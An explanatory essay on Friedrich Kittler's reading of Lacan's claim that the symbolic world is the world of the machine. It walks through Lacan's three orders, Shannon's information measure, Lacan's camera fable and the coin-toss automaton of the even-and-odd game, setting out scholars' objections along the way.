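# Friedrich Kittler on Lacan: "The World of the Symbolic – A World of the Machine"

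## Kittler's essay and the ideas it builds on

"The World of the Symbolic – A World of the Machine" is an essay by the German literary scholar and media theorist Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011) about the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan (1901–1981). Lacan taught that mental life depends on an order of language, law and number that no individual made or controls. He called this order the symbolic. Kittler argues that the symbolic is a machine in the sense used in cybernetics, information theory and computing.

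### The essay, its author and its title

Kittler spent his childhood in Rochlitz, a small town in Saxony, until his family left East Germany for the West in 1958. He studied German, Romance languages and philosophy at Freiburg, close enough to the French border that he could go to Strasbourg every fortnight for lectures on Lacan, according to Monoskop's wiki page *Friedrich Kittler*. Lacan came to Freiburg in January 1975. Kittler's Habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies a German scholar for a professorship, was so contentious that the faculty needed eleven reports before approving it, according to Heilmann and Schröter's *Friedrich A. Kittler*. They write that Kittler stopped looking for the meaning of literary works and instead studied the institutions and devices that allowed people to write and read them. He titled a collection he edited in 1980 *Austreibung des Geistes aus den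 Geisteswissenschaften*, roughly "driving the spirit out of the humanities", a pun on the German word for the humanities, which literally means "sciences of spirit".

The essay on Lacan dates from Kittler's years as a professor in Bochum. It first appeared in 1989 in *Literatur in einer industriellen Kultur* (pp. 521–536). Kittler reprinted it in 1993 in *Draculas Vermächtnis: Technische Schriften* (Reclam Leipzig, pp. 58–80), and Stefanie Harris translated it into English for *Literature, Media, Information Systems* (1997, pp. 130–146). Monoskop also lists Russian (2010) and Hungarian (2014) versions. The 1989 date matters somewhat to the argument because it is only three years after *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (1986), the book in which Kittler matched Lacan's concepts with the media of the late nineteenth century.

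A reviewer of the 1993 book for the magazine Mediamatic summarizes its thesis as saying that psychoanalysis is inconceivable without cybernetics and that consciousness is "only the imaginary interior of medial standards". The second statement means, roughly, that what people experience as their inner life is an effect of the technical norms by which a period stores, sends and processes signals. The thesis involves two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that Lacan could think as he did only because cybernetics and computers existed. The second is that the symbolic itself, according to Kittler, operates as a machine does. Someone could accept that Lacan learned from engineers and still deny that language is a machine. Someone could also think that language has always worked mechanically, regardless of who noticed it first.

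Kittler's title comes from Lacan, who remarked in his seminar of 1954–55, now known as Seminar II, that the symbolic world is the world of the machine. Weinberger's guest lecture at the University of Vienna, *Die Technologien des Unbewussten in Friedrich Kittlers ,Aufschreibesystemen’* (2012), cites a passage in which the literary scholar Joseph Vogl uses the German form of the sentence: "Die symbolische Welt, das ist die Welt der Maschine." Vogl takes it to mean that the symbolic has neither sense nor meaning, that it takes the form of algorithms, and that it turns the psychic apparatus into an information machine built of circuits. Kittler's title is a little more cautious, since "a world of the machine" leaves room for others, but it is hard to know how much weight to put on the indefinite article.

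### Three orders and a quarrel about the ego

Lacan sorted human experience into three orders: the imaginary, the symbolic and the real. He did not use "imaginary" simply to mean unreal, or "real" simply to mean reality.

Before her first morning at school, a girl called Anna looks in the hall mirror and sees a complete, composed schoolgirl with a satchel. She takes this figure to be herself, although it is an image outside her and looks more composed than she feels. Her identification with it belongs to what Lacan calls the imaginary, the order of images and likeness. Lacan thought that the ego forms in this way, when a child identifies with a reflection that looks more whole than the child's body feels.

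A teacher calls the register at school. Anna's name on it does not describe her. Her parents chose it before she could speak, and it identifies her in the classroom only because it differs from the other names on the list. Beside it the teacher marks her present or absent, so there is a mark for her even if she stays at home. The register is an example of the symbolic, an order of separate elements that function only through their differences from one another. Lacan calls such an element a signifier, the material mark or sound of a sign as opposed to its meaning.

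Anna also has a knot in her stomach, which the mirror does not show. If she tells the teacher that she is nervous, she uses a word that millions of other people have used for their own feelings, and something particular to hers is lost. Lacan calls what escapes both the image and the word "the real."

Lacan needed these distinctions for a dispute with Heinz Hartmann and the other ego psychologists, whose school was then dominant in the United States. They regarded the ego as a largely autonomous agency with its own capacities for perception, memory and judgement, and thought treatment should strengthen it. There is a sensible clinical case for this view, since a patient at the mercy of compulsions does seem to need some steadier part of the self, and the analyst needs some part of the patient to work with. Lacan's reply follows from his account of the mirror. If the ego is an image that the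 patient has mistaken for himself, an analyst who strengthens it reinforces the mistake. Bradley (2019), in *Lacan's War Games*, identifies Hartmann's school as the chief target of the whole seminar and draws out the consequence that matters most for Kittler. If the ego is only an object in the imaginary, consciousness can occur without a self-aware "I". Lacan illustrated the idea with a camera that goes on filming after humanity has vanished.

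The opening session, on 17 November 1954, contains the main points of Lacan's attack on the ego. In *Le moi dans la théorie de Freud et dans la technique psychanalytique*, the published transcript of the seminar, Lacan (1978) compares Freud's discovery to that of Copernicus, because Freud moved the subject away from the centre, which the ego had seemed to occupy. The "I" that speaks in the unconscious is not the ego, and the subject is not the individual organism that adapts more or less intelligently to its surroundings. Lacan complains that analysts have since let a pre-Freudian ego back in. He says that people find it difficult to believe that Socrates had no notion of an ego like theirs. But he dates the beginning of the modern ego to some time between the middle of the sixteenth century and the early seventeenth, and says that modern people believe in it because their civilisation teaches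 it to them from all sides. Kittler's phrase "so-called Man", his name for the self-conscious human subject, is in the same spirit, but Kittler adds the claim that media produced the ego, which Lacan does not make in this session.

### Cybernetics and Shannon's measure

In the early 1950s, engineers could offer a model of how an order might work without an ego. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had coined the name cybernetics from the Greek word for a steersman, and the subtitle of his 1948 book defined the field as the study of control and communication in the animal and the machine. Its basic device is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a set value and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. It can therefore keep the room at the set temperature without having any idea of a goal. Wiener came to such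 problems through his wartime work on predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and Kittler, whom Bradley quotes, called cybernetics "a theory of the Second World War".

In the same year Claude Shannon published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory. Shannon wanted to know how much a channel such as a telephone line has to carry, and for that purpose he set the meaning of messages aside. What counts is how uncertain the receiver is before the message arrives. If an outcome has probability *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p*, so that each halving of the probability adds one unit, the bit. The average surprise over all possible outcomes is

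H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over every outcome. For a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability ½, and log₂ ½ is −1. H is therefore ½ + ½ = 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads contributes 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.137 and tails contributes 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.332, which gives about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads gives 0 bits, because nobody learns anything from tossing it.

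The figure of 0.47 is the lower limit on the average number of binary digits per toss needed to record every result of the biased coin. Writing a 1 or a 0 for each toss takes one digit per toss. Fewer are needed if the tosses are grouped in pairs, with 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads and 111 for two tails. Two heads turn up in 81 per cent of pairs, so the average pair takes 1.29 digits, or about 0.65 per toss. Longer groups bring the average closer to 0.47. These figures don't depend on what the coin decides, and a fair toss yields one bit whether it settles a war or who washes the dishes.

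The same formula applies to the teacher's mark beside Anna's name. If Anna attends nine days in ten, regardless of what happened the day before, the daily mark carries 0.47 bits, and the knot in her stomach doesn't affect that figure. In Shannon's theory, a mark matters because of the other marks that could have stood in its place, which is close to what Lacan says of the signifier. But Shannon's measure requires a probability for every alternative, and Lacan's general account of the symbolic supplies none. Shannon and Lacan share the idea of a fixed stock of distinct elements, but not the quantity H.

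That idea depends on the contrast between discrete and continuous signals. A continuous signal can take any value within a range, as the pitch of Anna's voice does when she answers to her name. Any disturbance on the way becomes part of the signal, and the listener may be unable to separate the two. A discrete signal can take only a limited number of values. A crooked or smudged tick in the teacher's register is still a tick, so a secretary who copies the register can reproduce it perfectly. Shannon's theory covers both kinds of signal, but Lacan's symbolic is entirely discrete. Kittler makes the same distinction between handwriting, which flows, and typing, which in Weinberger's account is a selection from a countable stock of separate letters.

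### How cybernetics reached Lacan

Lacan spoke of "the cyberneticists" in his seminar without naming them. Liu (2010), in *The Cybernetic Unconscious*, identified them as two French mathematicians, Georges Guilbaud and Jacques Riguet. Guilbaud introduced game theory, information theory and cybernetics to French readers. He and Lacan were close friends from 1950 until Lacan's death. In 1951 they met often with the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and the linguist Émile Benveniste to look for links between mathematics and the social sciences. Riguet attended Lacan's seminar regularly, and he and Guilbaud were core members of the Cercle d'Études Cybernétiques, a Paris study circle. Guilbaud's popular book on cybernetics came out in 1954, shortly before Lacan took up the subject.

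Liu presents the identification as a reasonable assumption, not a documented fact, but the circumstances support it well. Guilbaud, in turn, cited Lacan's 1945 essay on a logical puzzle about prisoners in a lecture at the Sorbonne in March 1953, to support the view that guessing another person's thoughts is a problem for logic, not psychology. Lacan had already been working on formal puzzles of this type for years, and his friends gave him a larger theory, imported from America, to put them in.

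Scholars dispute how much Lacan took from cybernetics. They usually trace his idea of the symbolic to structural linguistics, from Ferdinand de Saussure by way of Lévi-Strauss and Roman Jakobson. Liu argues that his view of language in these years is closer to mathematicians' symbolic logic. Bradley is more reserved and describes Lacan's use of circuits, feedback and entropy as largely heuristic, a way of redescribing the ego, the drives and the symbolic order. If Bradley is right, Kittler takes literally what Lacan meant as an aid to thought. The linguistic and mathematical influences are also difficult to separate, because Jakobson was rewriting linguistics in the vocabulary of information theory at the time. Lacan could have absorbed Shannon's ideas from a linguist as easily as from a mathematician. The sequences of coin tosses that Lacan analysed in the seminar are better evidence on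 this point than his choice of words.

Lacan drew the year's work together in a public lecture on 22 June 1955, "Psychoanalysis and Cybernetics, or On the Nature of Language". A blog overview, *‘Psychoanalysis and Cybernetics, or on the Nature of Language’, by Jacques Lacan* (2023), summarizes the whole lecture. It is loose in places (it calls Norbert Wiener "Norman"), but the sequence of ideas is clear enough. Lacan divides the sciences into exact and conjectural. The exact sciences treat the real as something that always turns up in the same place, whether or not anyone sees it, and their great example is the solar system as a natural clock. The conjectural sciences, which grew out of the theory of games of chance, study combinations of places regardless of what occupies them. This change separates symbols from the things they used to mark. All symbols can be written with 0 and 1, and a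 message in the cybernetic sense is a sequence of such signs that need not mean anything. Cybernetics is in this respect a science of syntax, and meaning enters with human beings and their desires.

Towards the end Lacan asks what meaning is, and answers that the human being is not master of this primitive language but has been "thrown into it" and is "caught up in its gears". The first expression recalls the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, for whom people always find themselves in a situation they did not choose. Anna did not choose her name, her mother tongue or the alphabet that fixes her place in the register, and she could not have, since choosing them would have required a language. The second expression compares language to a train of gears, in which each wheel turns because the one before it turns. Lacan suggests that one signifier calls up the next in a similar way, by rules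 that hold whatever the speaker intends. This mixture of Heidegger and engineering was part of what attracted Kittler. Monoskop quotes a 2006 remark that, for Kittler, Foucault and Lacan offered ways of "returning to Heidegger without naming him".

The lecture still distinguishes people from machines. According to *‘Psychoanalysis and Cybernetics, or on the Nature of Language’, by Jacques Lacan*, Lacan held that the imaginary can't be eliminated from human speech. He gave the example that whatever fails to arrive on time in a machine drops out and has no further effect, while in a person it remains in suspense, unexpressed and insistent, as what psychoanalysts call the repressed.

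## A camera in a world without people: consciousness as recording

Lacan told his story about the camera on 8 December 1954, three weeks into the seminar. All living beings have vanished from the earth, and only waterfalls, springs, thunder and lightning remain. Lacan asks whether the image of a mountain in a lake still exists. He thinks it obviously does, because people can already build devices complicated enough to film the mountain and its reflection, develop the film without help, pack it into little boxes and put the boxes in the refrigerator. The camera could also film the Café de Flore, where the Paris existentialists used to sit, as it crumbles with nobody inside.

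Lacan then adds a photoelectric cell, which faces the image in the lake and sets off an explosion, and another machine, which records the echo. Some centuries later people return, through an arbitrary act of the God of Nicolas Malebranche, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that God sustains everything from moment to moment. They may have to relearn how to read a picture, but when they look at the film they will see the mountain, its reflection, and whatever moved in either.

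One reason the story needs a camera may be that a reflection has no fixed place on a lake. Light would bounce off the water anyway, but where the mountain appears in it depends on where one stands, so without an observer there is no particular view. The camera provides a viewpoint when nobody is there. LacanOnline's *Reading… Seminar II, Chapter IV* (2010) contrasts the story with the philosophy of George Berkeley, for whom to be is to be perceived. Nobody in Berkeley's day could have used film to answer him, and Lacan credits his own answer to the level that civilisation has reached. This part of Lacan's account fits Kittler's view that the available devices shape what people are able to think.

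Lacan argues against the belief, which he traces to Descartes, that whoever is conscious of something can also catch himself being conscious of it, so that an "I" accompanies every experience. He calls the filmed reflection a phenomenon of consciousness that no ego has perceived. He answers the objection that the ego must be hiding in the camera by saying that there is not a trace of it there. In what he calls a materialist definition, consciousness occurs whenever there is a surface that can produce an image. An image requires only that points in one place correspond to points in another. The surface may be a lake or the striate area at the back of the brain, where signals from the eyes arrive.

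Kittler follows this closely. "So-called Man, distinguished by his so-called consciousness, is unnecessary for this process", he writes in a passage that Bradley quotes, because mirrors in nature hold such images just as well as the brain's visual centre does. The comparison with the brain comes from Lacan, and it is only partly sound. Lacan says that any small piece of the striate area does the work of the whole, as a fragment of mirror can show an entire room. But damage to a small part of the area leaves a blind patch in the matching part of the visual field. The area does have the point-by-point correspondence that Lacan's definition requires, though in distorted form. Kittler adds the repeated "so-called" and concludes that Man is dispensable. Lacan wanted to dislodge the ego, and explained that he had removed "men" from the scene only because his listeners valued consciousness so highly.

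### What the story supports

Most people will grant that an image can exist unseen. A film that develops itself in a world without people shows the same mountain as one developed in a laboratory. Lacan is right that an illusion can be perfectly objective in this sense. LacanOnline gives the example of a photograph of a rainbow.

In the story, Lacan does not argue for the much larger claim that consciousness is nothing more than imaging of this kind. He asks his audience at the start to accept that a mirror image is already a phenomenon of consciousness, and later asks them to consider his definition "for a certain time", as part of an introduction. He calls the story an apologue, a fable with a moral, and says that he is cutting a Gordian knot, because some problems have to be abandoned unsolved. Someone may believe that being conscious of a mountain means that the mountain looks some way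 to somebody. She will say that the camera has a picture but no consciousness, and the story gives her no reason to change her mind.

Lacan did not accept the definition's most literal consequence either. A week later he mentioned Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, who found subjectivity throughout the universe and would have taken the fable as fact. Lacan said that this was far from his intention, and that he had not called the reflection a dream of the cosmos. But if consciousness is only an image on a surface, the lake is conscious and Fechner is right. Lacan probably means much less by "consciousness" than most people do. LacanOnline concludes that he separates it from the mental altogether, so that a device need only register something to count as conscious.

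Kittler's sentence about consciousness and media standards, reported in Mediamatic, does not follow from Lacan's definition alone. Kittler sets it against philosophers who still preach "the familiarity of one's self". A lake reflects without any standard, whereas engineers chose a film's speed, frame and sensitivity to light. Kittler's sentence therefore also requires that human experience take its form from norms like these. The camera story offers no evidence for that, since everybody whose experience the camera might have shaped is gone.

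The most important idea for Kittler's title is that Lacan links the machine to the unconscious rather than to consciousness. Lacan's remark that the symbolic world is the world of the machine comes directly after the camera story. He denies that the ego is in the camera but allows that the "I", the subject of the unconscious, has something to do with it. He explains that people are decentred because they are caught up in a play of symbols, and that engineers build machines out of the same play. Even the most complicated machines, he says, consist only of words. On this account, the picture on the film belongs to the imaginary, the order of images. The apparatus is a machine because it exposes, develops, boxes and stores the film in a series of steps that nobody needs to have in mind while it runs. Lacan similarly treats a dream as conscious, a shimmer of images like those in a mirror, and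 holds that the subject speaks elsewhere. The camera illustrates this division well but cannot be evidence for it, because an empty world has no unconscious to examine.

### Machines, animals and freedom

On 1 December, a week before he introduced the camera, Lacan had argued that human beings are freer than animals because they are more like machines. An animal, he said, is a jammed machine, because its surroundings have fixed some of its parameters. Human beings are more like machines in that they are "decomposed", or taken apart into elements. By freedom he meant "the multiplicity of possible choices".

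*Mediation and Metaxý*, an essay on animals and media, explains the paradox by distinguishing two kinds of machine. The animal resembles Descartes's clockwork automaton, which has a set number of tasks, while the symbolic resembles a universal Turing machine, a computer that can carry out any procedure that can be written as a program. Human beings are caught between the continuous images they share with animals and the separate symbols they share with computers. This explains Lacan's remark well, but it also shows how little he means by freedom. A computer that can run a million programs has many more possibilities than a thermostat, but it is no more able to choose among them. The contrast with animals is also too sharp, since a rat that learns to press a lever for food has changed at least one of its parameters.

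Lacan returned to the matter at the end of the year, when the psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni worried that language would become inhuman if it lost all contact with images. "No sentiment", Lacan replied. A machine is simply a succession of 0s and 1s, he said, so it is plainly not human, but one may also ask whether the human is "as human as all that". Bradley takes this exchange as the key to the camera story. He argues that Lacan did not care whether machines could be conscious, but wanted to know whether human consciousness is itself a kind of machine, a "species of automatic photography". But the 0s and 1s belong to the symbolic, and Lacan had associated photography with the image. In the same discussion he pointed out that people recognise a shape such as a circle at a glance, but a machine has to scan space point by point and apply complicated formulas. Computers now recognise shapes easily,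 though still by calculating, whereas a camera that stores a picture of a mountain does not recognise shapes at all.

### Who recognises the reflection?

Lacan's other machines that December were mechanical tortoises. The British neurophysiologist William Grey Walter had built small wheeled robots that steered by light and went back to recharge when their batteries ran low. Lacan imagines an unfinished tortoise whose mechanism starts working properly only when it perceives another tortoise that is already complete. From then on it goes wherever the other goes, and since both pursue the same thing, they eventually collide. This is his model of the ego and its mirror image. Lacan therefore uses machines to describe the ego as well as the symbolic, so the machine can't be identified with the unconscious alone. To prevent the collision, some rule has to give each tortoise its place, and each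 must be able to count itself as one among others, which Lacan says is the one thing a machine cannot do.

A philosopher in the audience, Jean-Bertrand Lefèbvre-Pontalis, objected the following week. He said there has to be someone for whom the word "like" has a meaning. Lacan had forgotten that people needed to come back before anyone could grasp the relation between the mountain and its reflection. Until then the film was an object and not a witness. Lacan answered that he did not want to demolish consciousness, only to strip the ego of its privileges, and that the subject speaks in the unconscious. This does not answer the point about the film. By the end of the year Lacan was citing with approval Lefèbvre-Pontalis's observation that there would be nothing at all without a speaking subject.

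The German philosopher Manfred Frank took a related objection much further. In *Was ist Neostrukturalismus?* (1984), a set of lectures published in English as *What Is Neostructuralism?* (1989), he argued that recent French philosophy had never reached the roots of a workable theory of the subject. He also thought that German philosophers had failed to appreciate the depth of the French case against the subject's central position. *La lectura del posestructuralismo en Manfred Frank* reports that recent surveys place him with Dieter Henrich in the Heidelberg School, which defends the subject but not everything that modern philosophy made of it.

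Frank gives a compact form of the argument in an essay in *Subjektivität denken* (Viertbauer and Hanke 2017). If self-consciousness arose when consciousness turned back and looked at itself, as many philosophers have thought, there would be two things, one that looks and one that it looks at. Frank asks how I could learn from a pair that I am one. Anna can see that the girl in the hall mirror moves when she does, but she cannot tell from this that the girl is herself unless she already has some acquaintance with herself. Similarly, if Lacan's camera filmed its own reflection in the lake, it would only store a picture of a camera. Frank also discusses a "self-blind" being, which can identify itself only as one object among others. Such a being could understand that anyone who wants to be at school by eight must leave now, and still have no reason to leave.

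This argument also applies to the camera, though Frank does not direct it there. Kittler may even have been targeting it when he scoffed at "the familiarity of one's self", since Frank uses the same word, familiarity, for the self-awareness that Stoic philosophers thought people have.

Lacan has a partial reply. He agrees that a mirror cannot teach anyone that she is one, since on his account she only mistakes the image for herself. But he argues that people unconsciously know themselves as one among others. He cites a game described by Freud, in which someone names random numbers and then says what comes to mind. The associations fit the person's history far better than chance would allow. Lacan also cites the Binet-Simon intelligence test, which asks children what is wrong with the sentence "I have three brothers, Paul, Ernest and me." The speaker has counted himself among his brothers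 without noticing that the person counting should be left out.

A program that lists everything running on a computer will list itself, so Lacan was wrong to say that a machine cannot count itself, but the program recognises itself no better than the camera would. And if Anna mistakes an image for herself, it must still be Anna who makes the mistake. Kittler could say that her sense of familiarity with herself is one more effect of media, but somebody would still feel that effect, and neither the lake nor the film explains that. Lacan is more convincing when he says that self-awareness shows people little of what governs their speech and actions. Frank need not disagree, since the early Romantic philosophers he defends held that the subject depends on something it does not control.

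### Why everyone has to disappear

Bradley asks why Lacan needed to get rid of the human race at all, since an unattended camera in an empty room would logically be enough. Bradley even thinks the extinction weakens the argument, because it suggests that the ego is essentially human after all. He looks for a political explanation.

Part of Bradley's answer concerns sovereignty. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described the state as an artificial man. The jurist Carl Schmitt later argued that Hobbes had thereby turned the whole state into a machine, including the ruler who was supposed to be its soul. In Schmitt's history of modern politics, the sovereign once directed this machine but has since been pushed aside, and it now runs by itself. Bradley suggests that Lacan's camera, which works without an ego in charge, shows the same change in a single mind.

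The other part concerns the atom bomb. In the mid-1950s the United States was adopting a policy of massive retaliation and building more bombers that could strike back after a surprise attack. Strategists later discussed systems that would retaliate even if the attack had destroyed the government that commanded them. Bradley sees a forerunner of these systems in the camera that keeps working when everyone is dead, and he emphasizes the photoelectric cell and its explosion. He also finds it surprising that Kittler, who derived cybernetics from the Second World War and Lacan's psychoanalysis from cybernetics, never asked whether that psychoanalysis was a theory of war.

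Bradley calls his link to Hobbes speculative and says that he does not attribute the nuclear politics to Lacan. He is right to be cautious, because Lacan blames the disappearance on Malebranche's God and introduces the explosion with a joke that nothing seems effective unless something blows up. The best evidence for Bradley's reading is Lacan's remark elsewhere in the seminar that the adding machine is far more dangerous to man than the atom bomb. A listener in 1955 could hardly have missed the comparison, but it makes the bomb the lesser danger. The end of the fable is also difficult for Bradley's reading, as he acknowledges in a footnote when he asks why people must come back to confirm that nobody needed them. Lacan's people return to look at the film, which no one would do after a nuclear war, and Lefèbvre-Pontalis had already given a reason why they must.

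## Coin tosses and the game of even and odd: language as a machine

In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a minister steals a compromising letter from the queen, and the detective Dupin gets it back. Dupin explains his method by describing an eight-year-old boy who wins all the marbles in his school at a guessing game. One player hides some marbles in his hand, and the other guesses whether the number is even or odd, winning a marble if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. The boy copies his opponent's expression and manner, notices what thoughts come to him, and so predicts the opponent's next move.

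Lacan brought the game into his seminar on 23 March 1955 by asking what it would mean for a machine to play it. A machine can't imitate an opponent's expression. Lacan also doubted that the boy's method was stable. Brahnam explains in *Primordia of Après-Coup, Fractal Memory, and Hidden Letters* that the boy identifies with an image of the other player, an imaginary relation that Lacan thought led to endless oscillation. If his opponent is likely to switch, the boy should guess accordingly, unless his opponent expects him to, and so on.

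Lacan's friend Guilbaud had raised a related objection in 1949, in a long review of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book on game theory. Liu quotes his complaint that Poe made the problem easy by making one player much more intelligent than the other. Two equally shrewd players can do no better than choose at random. If the player with the marbles picks even or odd at random with equal probability, the guesser will be right half the time, however well he understands his opponent's character. When the stakes are unequal, the players should still choose at random, but with unequal probabilities. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty, Holmes should get off the train early with a probability of 60 per cent.

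A machine could therefore gain an advantage only over a player who falls short of this ideal. If Anna tends to switch from even to odd after losing, a record of her games will show it, and a machine could bet on this tendency using only the record. Lacan then examined what structure a record can have, using the simplest one, a series of coin tosses.

### From tosses to digits

Lacan writes a plus or a minus for each toss, to stand for presence and absence. Brahnam connects these signs with a game that Freud's grandson played at eighteen months. The child said *fort* (gone) as he threw a cotton reel out of sight and *da* (here) as he pulled it back. The teacher's register marks Anna present or absent in much the same way.

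Lacan published the exercise in 1956 and extended it in 1966, but left out many intermediate steps. Matherat (2007) restores them in *Doublures et redoublements*. Lacan takes three consecutive tosses and writes 1 if they are all the same, 3 if they alternate, and 2 otherwise. Then he moves along by one toss and does it again. The series + + + − + + − − + − becomes 1 2 3 2 2 2 2 3.

Some sequences of digits never occur. For example, a 3 can't directly follow a 1, because a constant group ends with two equal tosses and an alternating group begins with two different ones. Matherat points out that the scheme is a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. It has four states because the digit 2 covers two kinds of group, labeled 2a and 2b in this table.

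| Last three tosses | State | Next toss repeats the last one | Next toss differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + or − − − | 1 | 1 | 2a |
| + + − or − − + | 2a | 2b | 3 |
| + − − or − + + | 2b | 1 | 2a |
| + − + or − + − | 3 | 2b | 3 |

The only way out of 1 leads to 2a. If more 2s follow, they alternate between 2a and 2b. Only 2b leads back to 1, and only 2a leads to 3. So a run of 2s that follows a 1 must end in a 1 if the number of 2s is even and in a 3 if it is odd. In the example, the 1 is followed by a single 2 and then a 3. Brahnam gives the general rule that a run of 2s between two identical digits is even, and a run between a 1 and a 3, in either order, is odd. Thus the four 2s near the end of the example lie between two 3s.

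### From digits to letters

Lacan then recodes the digits. He compares each digit with the one two places later, noting only whether each is symmetrical (1 or 3) or asymmetrical (2). Two symmetrical digits give α and two asymmetrical ones give γ. A symmetrical digit followed by an asymmetrical one gives β, and the reverse gives δ. The example becomes α γ β γ γ δ.

In the long run the four letters are equally common, and any letter can directly follow any other. But each letter limits which letters can appear two places later. If the first letter is α or δ, the third must be α or β. If the first is β or γ, the third must be γ or δ. When the first and fourth letters are fixed, only four of the sixteen possible pairs can fill the two places between them.

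These rules arise because a group of three tosses is symmetrical when its first and third tosses match. Each letter covers five tosses but therefore depends only on the first, third and fifth. It is α if those three are the same, γ if they alternate, and β or δ otherwise. The letters thus apply the original classification to every other toss. Neighbouring letters depend on entirely different tosses, so they can't restrict each other, but a letter shares two tosses with the next but one. This also explains why Matherat, after a long derivation, arrives at the same network for the letters as for the digits.

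The restrictions that Lacan calls law are redundancy in Shannon's terms, and Shannon's measure shows how strong they are. The digits 1 and 3 each turn up a quarter of the time and 2 turns up half the time, so independent digits would carry ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits each. Lacan's digits carry 1 bit, since only two equally likely moves are possible from any known state. Independent letters would carry 2 bits each, but Lacan's carry 1 because the letter two places back excludes half the alphabet. Both digits and letters carry 1 bit because each new symbol depends on one new toss, and no recoding can get more than one bit out of a fair coin toss.

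The coin remains as random as before, so someone who has memorised the whole network will still lose half her games of even and odd against it.

### Memory without a mind

Lacan needed the coin to be random. Matherat explains that the tosses represent a real without any structure, so any structure in the digits must come from the way Lacan symbolises them. Lacan concludes that the exercise brings out "the essential link between memory and law". The memory is the 3, which shows, without anyone having counted, that the number of 2s since the last 1 was odd. The law is that certain successions are impossible, although nobody has forbidden them. Lacan applies this to people: "The human subject doesn't foment this game, he takes his place in it." Freud's compulsion to repeat would then need no inner agent who wants to repeat.

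Brahnam finds a further effect that Lacan did not mention. The digits 2 2 fit four records of tosses: + + − −, − − + +, − + + − and + − − +. If the next digit is 1, the last two are ruled out. She sees this as a rudimentary form of Freud's idea that a later event can change the meaning of an earlier one. However, the extra digit changes only what a reader can infer about the tosses. Freud was concerned with a past event that begins to affect someone differently, and nothing in the network corresponds to that.

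The memory involved is also very modest. A push-button lamp has as much, since it is on or off depending on whether people have pressed the button an odd or an even number of times. Lacan doesn't need to say that the lamp remembers being pressed. He claims that a trace can persist and restrict what comes next without being anyone's recollection, and the lamp and the coins show that this is possible.

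Lacan had already described a more elaborate memory in January. He imagined sending a telegram from Paris to Le Mans with a request to forward it to Tours, then Sens, then Fontainebleau, then Paris, and so on for ever. The message keeps circulating whether or not anyone understands it, and he thought this came close to the compulsion to repeat. He treated Poe's stolen letter similarly. It passes from the queen to the minister to Dupin, and each takes on a role because of who holds it. Lacan said that the letter is the unconscious in so far as it wanders about. Poe never reveals what is in it, which suits this reading. But the minister has power over the queen only because the letter contains something she needs to hide, so the plot does depend on its meaning.

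### From the network to the computer

Lacan himself compared the symbolic with computers. In June 1955 he told the seminar that a suitably programmed machine could find an unknown prime number without thought. In his written text on Poe, he compared the movement of the signifier with "the rotating memories of our machines-that-think-like-men", as Riechert notes in *Machinic Extimacy*. In *Enigma*, Wilson takes Lacan to mean that binary code is the basis of language and the structure of the unconscious.

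Kittler therefore had good textual grounds for his title. According to Liu, he treats Lacan's three orders as differences of material and technology that go beyond linguistics, and identifies the symbolic with the typewriter or the computer. Bradley reports that Mark Hansen, in *Embodying Technesis*, welcomes Lacan's view of the symbolic as a circuit instead of a set of signifiers, but thinks it only partly frees technology from language. Liu cites John Johnston's *The Allure of Machinic Life* as a study of Lacan and cybernetics that Kittler inspired. She says Lacan came very close to agreeing with the cyberneticists that the brain is a machine of this kind. Their best argument came from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed that simplified neurons, which either fire or don't, can carry out logical operations.

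The coin-toss network is a much weaker machine than the computer in Kittler's argument. A universal machine can follow any program and, in theory, has unlimited memory. Lacan's network has four states and one fixed set of moves. It could never find his prime number, because a finite automaton can't test whether numbers of every length are prime. A physical computer also has finite memory, but it has so much, and is so easy to reprogram, that comparing it to a four-state network is not very informative.

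The same limit appears in the bracket version that Lacan added in 1966. He replaced β with an opening bracket and δ with a closing one, and found that the brackets never nest more than two deep, because the odd-numbered and even-numbered tosses form two separate series, each of which can have only one bracket open at a time. In 1977 the psychoanalyst Alain Didier-Weill gave him the formula "I know (that he knows (that I know (that he knows)))", and Lacan said that his bracketed text had been about precisely this. Matherat is puzzled, since the formula has three levels. A larger automaton could check three levels, or ten, but no finite automaton can check brackets of every depth. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that finite automata cannot handle English grammar for a similar reason, since clauses can be placed inside other clauses without any fixed limit. Poe's boy and his opponent could also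 keep guessing at each other's guesses without limit.

The larger gap in the argument is a lack of evidence, which even a far more powerful machine would not fill. The rules for the digits hold for any series with two values. If Anna's teacher recorded rainy and dry days and coded them in threes, a 3 would never follow a 1, but she would learn nothing about the weather from that. The same rules would hold for a patient's slips of the tongue. To learn something about the patient, an analyst would have to find an order in the slips that did not come from the coding. Coin tosses can't supply such evidence, because Lacan chose them for having no order of their own. Records of people's choices could in principle, and Lacan did get members of his seminar to play even and odd and report back to him.

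Lacan also gave human beings a role that the network leaves out. He said in June that signs acquire their meaning at the moment when "we stop the machine". Wright (2018), in *Lacan's Cybernetic Theory of Causality*, argues that Lacan sometimes comes close to posthumanism but emphasizes desire and the act, which have their own kind of time, rather than mechanical repetition. If so, Kittler adopted only part of Lacan's theory.

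### Is the mathematics sound, and where did it come from?

In *Fashionable Nonsense* (1998), the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont accused Lacan of using mathematical terms he did not understand and of giving no reason to think the mathematics was relevant to psychoanalysis. Most of their examples come from his later work on topology and imaginary numbers. Liu objects that they ignored the game theory and information theory behind his exercises. She also cites Arkady Plotnitsky, who questioned Sokal and Bricmont's own grasp of complex numbers, and a defence of Lacan by the psychoanalyst Bruce Fink.

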